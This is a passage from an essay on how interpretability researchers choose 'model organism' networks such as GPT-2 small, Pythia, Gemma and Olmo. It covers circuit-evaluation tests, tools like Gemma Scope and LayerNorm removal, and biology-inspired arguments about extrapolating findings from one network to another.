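A list of heads with plausible functions could still be wrong, so the team set three tests. Let *F*(*M*) be the average logit difference of the whole model *M*, and *F*(*C*) the average when every head outside the circuit *C* is mean-ablated.

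A circuit is **faithful** if it does about as well on its own as the full model does, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

**Completeness** requires that nothing important is missing. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which can do the whole task. A researcher who finds only one will pass the first test. The omission shows up when the researcher removes that mechanism and the model carries on without it. So for every set *K* of heads in the circuit, removing *K* from both should leave the two about equal:

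|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, too many to try them all. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did removing one whole class at a time. But when the team searched for the worst case by adding heads to *K* one at a time to widen the gap, they found sets with gaps as large as 3.09. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team had no explanation for them.

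**Minimality** requires that every head contributes to the circuit. For each head, there should be some set *K* such that removing the head in addition to *K* makes a real difference to the circuit. Every head passed, since removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though for some heads the change was not much larger than that.

The team also tried a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads, which showed that faithfulness alone is a weak test. The smaller circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete. In the worst-case search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

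Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make GPT-2 small fail. If the network depends on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They added a middle sentence that names Mary a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk. The network then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a middle sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

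Wang and colleagues compared their work to the study of model organisms. They expected a detailed account of one task in one network to reveal phenomena that occur more widely. Their circuit covers 1.1% of the pairs of attention head and token position in GPT-2 small.

### Pythia

OpenAI released only the final weights of GPT-2 small, so outside researchers can't study how it developed during training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia* to make that kind of study possible. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size once on the full dataset and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, which makes 16 models. All 16 were trained on public text in the same order. EleutherAI later added smaller models, down to 14 million weights.

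Each Pythia training run took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens. The team saved a checkpoint before training, ten more at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then one every thousand steps, for a total of 154 per run. GPT-2 has one per model, and no comparable family offered more than 30 for all its sizes.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. In GPT-2 the MLP in each layer works on the stream after attention has added to it. In Pythia the two work side by side on the same input:

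stream after = stream before + attention(stream before) + MLP(stream before)

Builders of very large models were adopting this arrangement, but the usual advice was to avoid it below about 6 billion weights. The team used it at every size to keep the models as alike as possible apart from size, and found that they still performed about as well as other models of their size. The 160-million-weight version has 12 layers of 12 heads and a stream of 768 numbers, the same as GPT-2 small, so it is a natural second network for testing a GPT-2 result.

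One of the first findings relied on the training text, checkpoints and range of model sizes that the team had released. Earlier researchers had noticed that language models answer questions better when the relevant terms are common in the training text. To find out when this link appears, Biderman and colleagues counted the terms and compared the counts with accuracy at successive checkpoints. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, a correlation emerged after about 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly never showed it. The team therefore needed the larger models to detect the effect and the intermediate checkpoints to date it.

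The team also reran the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models scored lower on a test of gender bias. Results like these link behaviour to training but don't explain the computation in between. To explain that, researchers still have to do the kind of work that Wang and colleagues did.

### Gemma and Gemma Scope

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google, which does not publish the training data. Much of its appeal to interpretability researchers comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a collection of trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 that anyone can download. Sparse autoencoders for a modern model are expensive to train. Before this release, companies had trained several of the most ambitious ones on private models, and most of that work covered a single layer.

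In the two smaller models they trained dictionaries at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. With two dictionary sizes at each place, that comes to

(26 + 42) layers × 3 places × 2 sizes = 408 autoencoders

along with some extras, including dictionaries for three layers of the largest model. The work took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Lieberum and colleagues wanted full coverage because a dictionary for one layer can show what that layer represents, but tracing a circuit means following features from layer to layer.

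The dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. To measure the effect of these errors, the team replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones and checked how much worse Gemma became at predicting text. Errors in the residual stream did more harm than errors in the attention or MLP output. The team suspects this is because every later layer depends on the stream, while any one layer adds only a little to it.

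Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding the part of a network that holds a known piece of information, such as the position of the right answer. Features from sparse autoencoder dictionaries did no better than plain neurons. The best method was a supervised one, which researchers train to find the information they have specified. This result is evidence against using the dictionaries to find something already specified. It has less bearing on using them to suggest ideas, as Kissane and colleagues did with the position signal in GPT-2 small.

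*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, including the versions trained for chat, and added transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, again with only a few active dictionary items. If researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, they can compute the direct effect of an item in one layer on an item in a later layer by multiplying and adding, and then draw a graph of the items that led to a particular token.

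Another version lets one item contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. McDougall and colleagues tested it in the chat version of the 1-billion-parameter model, using the unfinished prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which calls for an abbreviation. It accounted for the same share of the influence with fewer items. Its size grows with the square of the number of layers, and they trained it only for the two smallest models.

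Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced the release, reports a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. Few universities could pay for that, so one well-funded team's choice of Gemma makes it the cheapest modern option for everyone else. Researchers have used the new collection in work such as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which studies what further training changes inside a model.

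### What researchers were using by late 2026

The available counts all show research concentrated on a few models, though none covers exactly the set of papers relevant here. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research up to July 2025 on how language models handle syntax. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that reads text in both directions, accounts for 30% of the results. BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT together account for 62%. The reviewers say BERT dominates partly because it was available early.

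Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, recorded the largest open-weight model used in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models existed by then, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues blame the difficulty of running them. They built a shared service that lets researchers experiment on large models remotely.

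*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about models from papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The Llama, GPT and Mistral families appear most often. But the catalogue covers all kinds of research on models, not just interpretability, and many of the findings concern closed GPT models whose internals outsiders cannot examine.

There seems to be no count of the networks studied in interpretability papers from 2026, so it is partly guesswork which ones have become standard. Researchers use both old and new networks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi were still working on GPT-2 small in May 2026. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study on GPT-2 small and a Pythia model, then added Meta's Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues included Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it performed well for its size and few people had studied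 its internals. Qwen has since become the most downloaded open model family, with almost a billion downloads by March 2026, but downloads are a poor guide to what interpretability researchers study. It is also unclear how many of these researchers use gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025.

Far fewer models suit questions about training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) lists Pythia and OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as options for researchers who need several random seeds or checkpoints. It also notes that developers make most models for particular research or commercial purposes, so even studying every available model would not give a representative sample of possible models.

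## What makes a network a good model organism

GPT-2 small became common in interpretability research largely through habit, but researchers have also proposed criteria for choosing a model deliberately. Conjecture published a short list in 2022, and Sharkey and colleagues drew on it for a very similar list in 2025.

### The criteria for networks

Both lists include open release. If anyone can download the weights, a team that doubts a result can rerun the experiment on exactly the same network. Both also include low cost and ease of use, which determine how many people can take part and how many experiments each person can run.

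Typicality is how closely a network resembles the networks researchers want to learn about. Without it, they have little reason to expect a finding to hold in other networks. Sharkey and colleagues want a network to be representative of many systems and many phenomena, much as Ankeny and Leonelli want a model organism to be broad in scope and target.

Training a network from several random seeds lets researchers check statistically whether a feature is a regular product of the training recipe or an accident of one run. For example, they might find that a certain kind of head appears in nine of ten runs. Conjecture suspected that only small networks would meet this criterion, since every extra seed requires a full training run.

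The last criterion is a training process that others can replicate, with saved checkpoints and a record of the data used at each step. Researchers can then find when a mechanism appeared, resume training from a checkpoint just before that point on different text, and see whether the mechanism still forms.

### The longer list from biology

Biologists consider more factors when they choose an organism. In *How to choose your research organism*, Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues identified twenty criteria in five clusters. They started with more than 160 articles that cite Krogh's principle, then added interviews and their own observations in laboratories.

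| Cluster | Criteria for organisms | Closest counterpart for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | ease of supply, phenomenal access, ethical considerations | downloadable weights; whether the network has the ability in question |
| Tractability | standardisation, viability and durability, responsiveness, available methods, researcher risks | identical copies; software for reading and changing activations |
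| Resourcing | previous use, epistemic resources, training requirements, informational resources | published circuits, labelled dictionaries, tutorials |
| Economies | institutional support, financial considerations, community support, affective and cultural attributes | computing costs; other people who use the network |
| Promise | commercial applications, comparative potential, translational potential, novelty | versions in several sizes and seeds; typicality |

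A few of these criteria have no real counterpart for networks. A network can't injure or infect the person studying it, as snakes and pathogens can. Viability and durability matter little, because a file of weights doesn't deteriorate as the frog *Rana pipiens* did after a few months in captivity. Ethical considerations rule out much research on primates, but neither list for networks includes them. Responsiveness, or how easily an experimenter can get at the process of interest, distinguishes the tortoise from other animals in lung research. It hardly distinguishes one open network from another, because researchers can read and overwrite every activation in all of them.

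Some criteria that neither list names also apply to networks. One is previous use, which Conjecture itself gave as the reason biologists study flies. Another is phenomenal access, or whether the organism shows the phenomenon clearly enough to study. For example, yeast is a worse choice than the mouse for cancer genetics, and GPT-2 small is a bad choice for studying arithmetic because it can't add. Conversely, none of the twenty criteria matches a replicable training process, since biologists can seldom rerun an organism's evolution from a saved point.

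According to Dietrich and colleagues, some criteria rule candidates out altogether, while others only count for or against them. They concluded that no general table of trade-offs is possible, because the weight of each criterion depends on the research situation. Biologists may also change the question to suit the organism. Before submersibles, for example, someone interested in how deep-sea fish hunt could have studied freshwater predators instead.

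### When the easier network is the less typical one

Conjecture saw a conflict between typicality and ease of interpretation, and gave SoLU networks as the example. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, set out to build a transformer whose neurons are easier to read. They changed the fixed function that each MLP layer applies to its neurons. The usual function handles every neuron separately. Theirs makes the neurons compete:

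SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer, and softmax turns that list into shares that add up to 1. A feature that uses a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays about the same. A feature spread over four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

On its own, this change made the networks perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. With the LayerNorm, SoLU networks of up to about 50 billion weights performed as well as ordinary networks within 5% of their size.

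Some of the researchers tested how easy the neurons were to interpret by examining 60 from a SoLU network and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which network each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In networks of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer network, it raised the share only from 33% to 42%, so the benefit was smallest in the network closest in size to the models people most want to understand.

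The gain may also be partly an illusion. LayerNorm scales up activations when they are all small, so it can restore the spread-out features that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that SoLU makes some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations. They later added a note that they had lost confidence in their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does the rest of the time. Still, they reported understanding many early-layer neurons in SoLU networks, after making almost no progress on those layers in ordinary transformers. For instance, one neuron responds to the word "die" only in German text.

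Researchers can also simplify a network that is already standard. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before every attention and MLP part and again before it computes the logits. The troublesome step is a division:

LayerNorm(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ* × *γ* + *β*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the residual stream at that position, and *γ* and *β* are fixed after training. The stream is a sum of contributions from separate components, but *σ* depends on all of them together. Removing one head changes *σ*, which changes the effect of every other component on the logits. This is the rescaling step that the sum for a one-layer transformer left out.

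In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced LayerNorm's *σ* with a constant, its average over a few passages. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the network beyond repair. Heimersheim therefore continued training GPT-2 small on web text similar to its original training data while making the replacement in a few LayerNorms at a time, starting with those before the MLPs. Performance dropped sharply after some replacements and then recovered. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

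The usual measure of how much removing LayerNorm worsens the network's predictions is the loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual next token), so lower is better. On the Pile, a collection of varied text, the loss was 2.90 without LayerNorm and 2.85 for a copy that kept it and had the same extra training. The altered network therefore gives the right token about 5% less probability on average. Heimersheim estimated that this is like shrinking the network from 117 million weights to 93 million, and proposed that the field adopt the altered version as its model organism in place of the original.

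Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, which raised loss by between 0.03 and 0.10 on a filtered version of the Pile. A common shortcut for finding a head's direct effect on the logits is to assume that *σ* would stay the same without that head. The shortcut's average error was 49% of the size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 small, and zero in the version without LayerNorm. But removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, more accurate on the two-name sentences, although researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors.

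The altered networks also differ from the originals in ways that could mislead researchers. Baroni and colleagues found them overconfident and recommend caution in using them as proxies for the originals. The largest had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, against 2.4 for the original, because it was wildly overconfident on a tiny number of passages.

Even so, I think a simplified copy of an existing network is a better compromise than a new design. A researcher who finds a circuit in the altered GPT-2 small can look for the same heads in the original, whereas a SoLU network has no ordinary counterpart with matching neurons. This problem is worse for weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero.

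### Small enough to study, large enough to be interesting

Size creates a second conflict, because the networks that take the least compute to run lack many of the abilities worth explaining. Conjecture's answer was to have several model organisms of different sizes. In practice, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the open-weight models used in interpretability papers have fallen further behind those that developers release, with the gap in size growing from 2.7-fold in 2019–2020 to 10.3-fold in 2024.

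Some researchers consider small size a scientific advantage. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) uses GPT-2 small to test whether language models learn natural languages more easily than artificial ones with rules that no human language follows. It compares the network to a white mouse and argues that a much larger model could learn the impossible languages by memorising them, which would hide any preference for natural ones. That is a good reason to use a small network, but the paper also claims that results from GPT-2 small transfer easily to most large language models because they share an architecture. The two arguments are in tension, since a larger model that memorised the impossible languages would give a different result.

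### How a network becomes entrenched

A network can also attract researchers simply because others have used it. Dietrich and colleagues describe how biologists tend to stay with the species they trained on, because learning to keep an animal alive and run experiments on it takes a long time. The biologist Stefania Castagnetti, who works on less common species, said that "for each animal, we have to start all over again".

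Researchers who study the same network can also check each other's results, as Sharkey and colleagues wanted. Earlier researchers had identified "confidence neurons" in GPT-2, which seemed to adjust the confidence of its next-token predictions by acting through LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues located three of them in GPT-2 medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. This made predictions worse in the original network but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, as the earlier explanation implied. If each team had studied a different network, a failure to find the effect could have meant either that the explanation was wrong or that the networks differed.

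The same process can lock a field into one organism. Dietrich and colleagues quote a physiologist's complaint that some animals "corner the market", so that biologists stop exploring alternatives that might be better. Baroni and colleagues say they chose the GPT-2 family because it is ubiquitous in interpretability research, and their work now gives others one more reason to choose it. Each such choice makes sense for the team making it. A team that switches to a better network has to rebuild the tools, while most of the benefit goes to later teams.

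Methods can also become fitted to the standard network. An early version of the procedure for removing LayerNorm worked on GPT-2 small but failed on the larger GPT-2 models until the team added a penalty that kept the spread of the residual stream steady. The team found the problem only because they tried the larger models.

An entrenched model organism can be replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers were using guinea pigs to study human epilepsy by 1899, but rats and mice later replaced the guinea pigs. Gemma's ready-made tools could similarly help it replace entrenched networks.

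### Choosing a network for three questions

The best network to study depends on the research question. A researcher might choose among GPT-2 small, the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a chat version of Gemma 3, and Olmo 3, a recent member of the Allen Institute for AI's fully open model family.

| Question | GPT-2 small | Pythia | Gemma 3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a mechanism recur across seeds? | one run only | first choice | one run only | second choice |
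| Where did a stored fact come from? | no training data | second choice | no training data | first choice |
| How does a chat model refuse a request? | no chat training | no chat training | first choice | second choice |

To find out whether a mechanism recurs across seeds, a researcher needs several networks that differ in little but their seed, which is why *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points to Pythia. Olmo 3 is the second choice because its recipe is public, although repeating its training would be very expensive. Ai2's newer Olmicro models may be more practical. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, describes five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, released with checkpoints and training code. A researcher can still take a hypothesis from GPT-2 small, such as the two-name circuit, and test it in the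 Pythia runs.

Tracing a stored fact to its source requires the training text, which rules out GPT-2 small and Gemma. Gemma's dictionaries might help show where the fact is stored, but not which documents it came from. Pythia has public data in a known order and frequent checkpoints, so a researcher could search the text used in training just before the fact appeared in the model. But Biderman and colleagues found a link between training text and factual accuracy that was mostly absent in models this small. Olmo 3 is larger, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* promises "full traceability back to training data".

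Phenomenal access matters most when choosing a model for studying refusal. Developers train chat models to turn down certain requests, and neither GPT-2 small nor Pythia had that training. A researcher could add it, but would then be studying a behaviour they had created themselves. Gemma 3 is the best choice because Gemma Scope 2 covers its chat versions. However, Olmo 3 is better for finding out at which stage of training the model learned to refuse, because its makers released the intermediate stages along with the finished model.

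GPT-2 small, the most familiar of the four, is not the first choice for any of these questions, but it is much better suited to questions about methods. To test a program that searches for circuits, a researcher needs a network in which people have already found one by hand. In GPT-2 small, the researcher can compare the program's output with the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described.

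## The argument from a studied network to an unstudied one

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a large chat model picks the right name in a two-name sentence, and the only detailed evidence is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. To conclude that the chat model probably uses the same mechanism, the researcher needs four premises:

1. The mechanism is really present in GPT-2 small.
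2. It arose from general causes, such as the task, the training data, the architecture and the optimiser, and not from accidents of that one network.
3. The chat model shares those causes.
4. Nothing in the chat model, such as its greater size or its later training, has displaced the mechanism.

If the researcher is 80% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If a premise fails, the chat model might still have the mechanism for some other reason, but this argument would not be evidence that it does.

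### Whether the mechanism is real, and what caused it

A convincing account of a mechanism can leave out something important. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give the example of drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Doctors thought extra beats led to sudden deaths after a heart attack, so they expected the drugs to prevent them. But the drugs also set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo.

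A mechanism can also behave differently outside the laboratory. In laboratory tests, the herbal remedy St John's wort boosts enzymes that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower levels of the steroids measured, presumably because the body compensated. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences generated from templates, so the circuit may not describe how GPT-2 small handles names in ordinary prose.

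Interpretability researchers can deal with this problem much more easily than doctors can, because they can repeat an intervention on thousands of new sentences. They can also limit the claim to what survived the tests. For example, the evidence that certain late heads copy the name is stronger than the evidence that the list of 26 heads is complete.

It is harder to show that the mechanism had general causes. The direct check is to retrain the model with other seeds, but outsiders can't do this for GPT-2 small because they don't have its training data. Instead, they can argue that training favours the mechanism. Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* recommends looking for mechanisms that work directly on tokens and clearly help to predict the next one, as induction heads do.

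But this argument supports a shared function better than a shared mechanism. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, describe how mammals get rid of phenol, a toxic chemical, by attaching another molecule to it so that it dissolves in water and leaves the body. Humans attach sulphate to 80% of the phenol and glucuronic acid to 12%. In rats the figures are 45% and 40%, while pigs use glucuronic acid for 95%. LaFollette and Shanks call inferring a shared mechanism from a shared function the "modeller's functional fallacy". Similarly, training rewards a language model for predicting "Mary", whichever heads it uses.

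The architecture requires some attention heads to carry information about the names to the end of the sentence. But it doesn't establish that the chat model has separate heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, as GPT-2 small does. General causes therefore support the first part of the circuit much better than the rest.

### Whether the target shares the causes, and what else it contains

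Outsiders often can't compare the causes, because the makers of most frontier models keep the training data secret. This hardly matters for name-copying, since any large collection of ordinary text contains repeated names. The same reasoning would not work for a mechanism that depends on a rare kind of document.

LaFollette and Shanks raise a more difficult problem. Suppose one animal has mechanisms *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, and another has *a*, *b*, *c*, *x* and *y*. A drug that acts on *a*, *b* and *c* produces some response in the first animal. We can expect the same response in the second only if *a*, *b* and *c* work independently of the parts that differ. Transformer components are seldom independent, because each layer takes its input from a stream that all the earlier layers have added to. A head in the chat model could have much the same weights as one in GPT-2 small and still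 do something else because its input is different.

Researchers can partly test whether a circuit works independently of the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues' circuit still worked well when every other head was mean-ablated, so it doesn't rely heavily on sentence-specific information from those heads. But this doesn't show that the circuit would work with whatever components the chat model has in their place.

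Even if the causes are the same, something else in the target can override the mechanism. The drug benoxaprofen worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but later killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail old people have reduced liver function. Howick and colleagues think doctors should have foreseen the danger from what was known about ageing and the drug.

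There are comparable warning signs for networks. A larger network has room for additional mechanisms, and chat training rewards outputs other than the most likely next word. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the much larger Llama 3.1 did worse on the two-name sentences than GPT-2 small. The larger model may have lost the mechanism, or it may have kept it alongside others that favour different continuations. If the developer has released both the original model and the chat version, a researcher can look for the mechanism before and after chat training. Otherwise, support for this premise has to come from what has happened to similar mechanisms in other large models.

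### The extrapolator's circle

The premises about the target create a circularity that LaFollette and Shanks noticed in animal research. They hold that a result in an animal can establish something about humans only if there are no causally relevant differences between the two. But researchers can be confident of this only after testing humans, and they use animals largely to avoid such tests. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In the case of networks, a researcher must study the chat model to find out whether GPT-2 small resembles it closely enough, and by then GPT-2 small seems unnecessary.

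One response is to assume that the two networks are alike until someone finds a relevant difference, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that ignorance would then, oddly, make extrapolation easier to justify, because researchers who know very little about two systems will also know of few differences between them.

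Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the model organism. They then compare it with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. They can often skip early steps, because an early difference matters only if it changes something later. If every effect must pass through a particular late step, called a bottleneck, a comparison there can take the place of comparisons at several earlier steps.

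Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. It causes cancer in rats, but studies in mice did not find this effect, so researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first is similar in all three species. In the second, mice detoxify the product of the first very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rats, this product then binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, and researchers found the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish. Without testing aflatoxin on people, they concluded that the rat was the better model.

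Howick and colleagues don't think this escapes the circle, because researchers know which steps are similar only from human studies, which make the rat studies redundant. They add that a substance might bypass the supposed bottleneck by an undiscovered route, as the heart drugs did.

The point about bottlenecks is serious, but calling the rat experiments redundant seems too strong. The cells in a dish showed a mutation but not a tumour, and population studies had found only a correlation between aflatoxin and human cancer. The rats showed the complete sequence from poison to tumour, which gave researchers a reason to care about those steps in human cells.

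For networks with open weights, the circle is not much of an obstacle, because finding a circuit takes far more work than checking for one. After Wang and colleagues found the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, anyone could use a program to score every head in another open-weight model by how strongly it copies names, then test the highest-scoring ones by patching. GPT-2 small then serves as a source of hypotheses, a use that LaFollette and Shanks accept even for animals very unlike humans. Elie Metchnikoff, for instance, developed the theory that cells fight infection after watching digestion in the mobile cells of starfish larvae.

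### When the target's weights are closed

Comparative process tracing requires access to at least some of the target's intermediate steps. An outsider studying a closed model sees only the text it produces and perhaps the probabilities of some tokens. The output is a kind of bottleneck because every mechanism has to act through it. But comparing models there isn't useful, because many different mechanisms can produce the same answer, such as "Mary".

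A researcher can learn more from a model's unusual errors than from its right answers. Adding an extra mention of Mary to the sentences made GPT-2 small fail much more often, and a researcher could try the same sentences on a closed model. If its errors did not rise, the model would probably not be relying on this mechanism alone. If they did rise, that would be only weak evidence for the mechanism, because any method of discarding repeated names should fail in the same way.

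Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, discuss two other kinds of evidence that biologists use when they can't demonstrate a mechanism in the target. One is finding the mechanism in several other species. For networks, this means looking for it in open-weight models that differ in size, maker and architecture. If all of them have it, a closed model with a similar design probably does too. This is the most practical option for outsiders, but the inference depends on how much the closed model resembles the open ones.

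The other kind of evidence is a track record. If related drugs have usually affected mice and humans alike, a biologist may expect the same of a new one without tracing how it works. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's method the best analysis so far but allows that some extrapolations may not need it.

LaFollette and Shanks warn that a track record is useful only if the past cases are representative. Suppose rats and humans reacted alike to thirty carcinogens, but twenty-four of these were closely related hydrocarbons. We could infer little from this agreement about other chemicals. Similarly, a long record of success with name-copying circuits is weak evidence that a circuit for refusing requests will transfer. LaFollette and Shanks also note that researchers seldom report experiments in which an animal proved a poor model, so the published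 success rate is probably too high.

### How the same data supported opposite verdicts

Being able to study the target directly doesn't settle every dispute, because researchers still have to decide what to compare. By 2013 doctors had run nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block inflammation in critically ill patients, and all had failed. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, asked whether the mice used in such research respond as people do. They measured gene activity in the blood cells of patients with burns or other severe injuries and of volunteers given a bacterial toxin, and compared it with data from mice that had similar conditions.

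Seok and colleagues selected 4,918 genes that had changed in activity in humans and had a counterpart in mice. They measured agreement with *R*², which is 0 when there is no linear relationship between two sets of changes and 1 when one set predicts the other perfectly. *R*² was 0.91 between human burns and other human injuries, but at most 0.09 between any human condition and any mouse model. Mouse and human genes changed in the same direction 47–63% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

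Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015). *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* (2023) explains that they considered only genes that had changed significantly in both species.

The measured agreement between species can depend heavily on which genes are counted. Suppose 100 genes change in humans, 30 of those also change in mice, and 27 of the 30 change in the same direction. Someone who counts all 100 human genes finds that mice reproduce 27% of the response, while someone who counts only the 30 that changed in both species finds 90% agreement. Both calculations are correct. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (2016) attributes the contradiction to the lack of standard methods for such analyses,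 which leaves room for bias.

However, the two selections are not equally useful for extrapolation. A researcher who has only mouse data has to start from the genes that changed in mice, because picking out the genes that changed in both species requires the human data. When Seok and colleagues selected genes by their change in mice as a check, the correlations involving the mouse models rose only slightly, to 0.22 at most. That supports their position on the narrow question of whether the mouse data alone would have predicted the human response.

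The same disagreement could easily arise over circuits. Suppose two teams look for the 26 heads of the two-name circuit in a new model. Both find counterparts for ten heads, and nine of these behave as expected. One team could report 90% agreement (9 out of 10) and the other 35% (9 out of 26). They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand which heads to include in the total.

### What it means for two networks to have the same circuit

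The teams also need to agree on what makes a head in one network the counterpart of a head in another. They can't match heads by number, even between networks of the same design, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, would not change what the network computes. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence", or ways in which components of two networks can match. The claims below illustrate these axes using name-mover heads and are not findings.

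| Axis | What matches | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what the component does | Both networks have heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence. |
| Positional | where it is, in absolute or relative terms | In both, these heads are in the last third of the layers. |
| Developmental | when it appears in training | In both, they appear after about 2 billion tokens. |
| Relational | how it interacts with other components | In both, they receive a signal from heads that detect the repeated name. |
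| Configurational | the geometry of its weights or activations | In both, their weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights. |

Trott argues that two heads must at least do the same thing to count as the same mechanism, however similar they look. Athéa and Heck describe a similar case in biology. A single-celled relative of animals has a gene that closely resembles one for an important protein in animal synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. In the single-celled organism, the protein is found in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job.

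Matches on the other axes make it more likely that two components with the same function are the same mechanism. Induction heads match well on these axes. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and with similar histories in training, and they always work with a previous-token head. Components can also match more closely on one axis than on another. In Trott's own experiment with a simpler kind of head, the time at which the heads appeared was much more consistent than their position.

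How close a match researchers need depends on what they want to do. If they only want to know whether a chat model has heads that copy names, a functional match is enough. If they want to change its answers by ablating the heads that feed the name movers, they need a relational match as well, or they may ablate heads that play no part in the task.

Trott argues that even if programs could find the circuits in any new network automatically, researchers would then have an enormous number of circuits and would still need terms for describing what they have in common. A theory that predicts which networks share a mechanism would also be a sign that the field understands why networks learn what they do.

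### Universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. If the strong form is true, nearly everything researchers find in one such network recurs in the others. Chris Olah and colleagues, who began the Circuits project on InceptionV1, wrote in 2020 that researchers could then compile a "periodic table of visual features". If only the weak form is true, some features and circuits recur, and researchers have to study the rest of each new network from scratch. Olah and colleagues thought that if even the weak form were mostly false, the field would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

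If strong universality held, researchers could expect a model trained similarly to GPT-2 small to have the same circuits, without arguing for each circuit separately. But a few well-documented exceptions would refute it. Weak universality is much safer to claim but nearly impossible to refute, because a handful of recurring features would make it true. It supports a particular extrapolation only if researchers name the mechanism and the class of networks in which they expect to find it.

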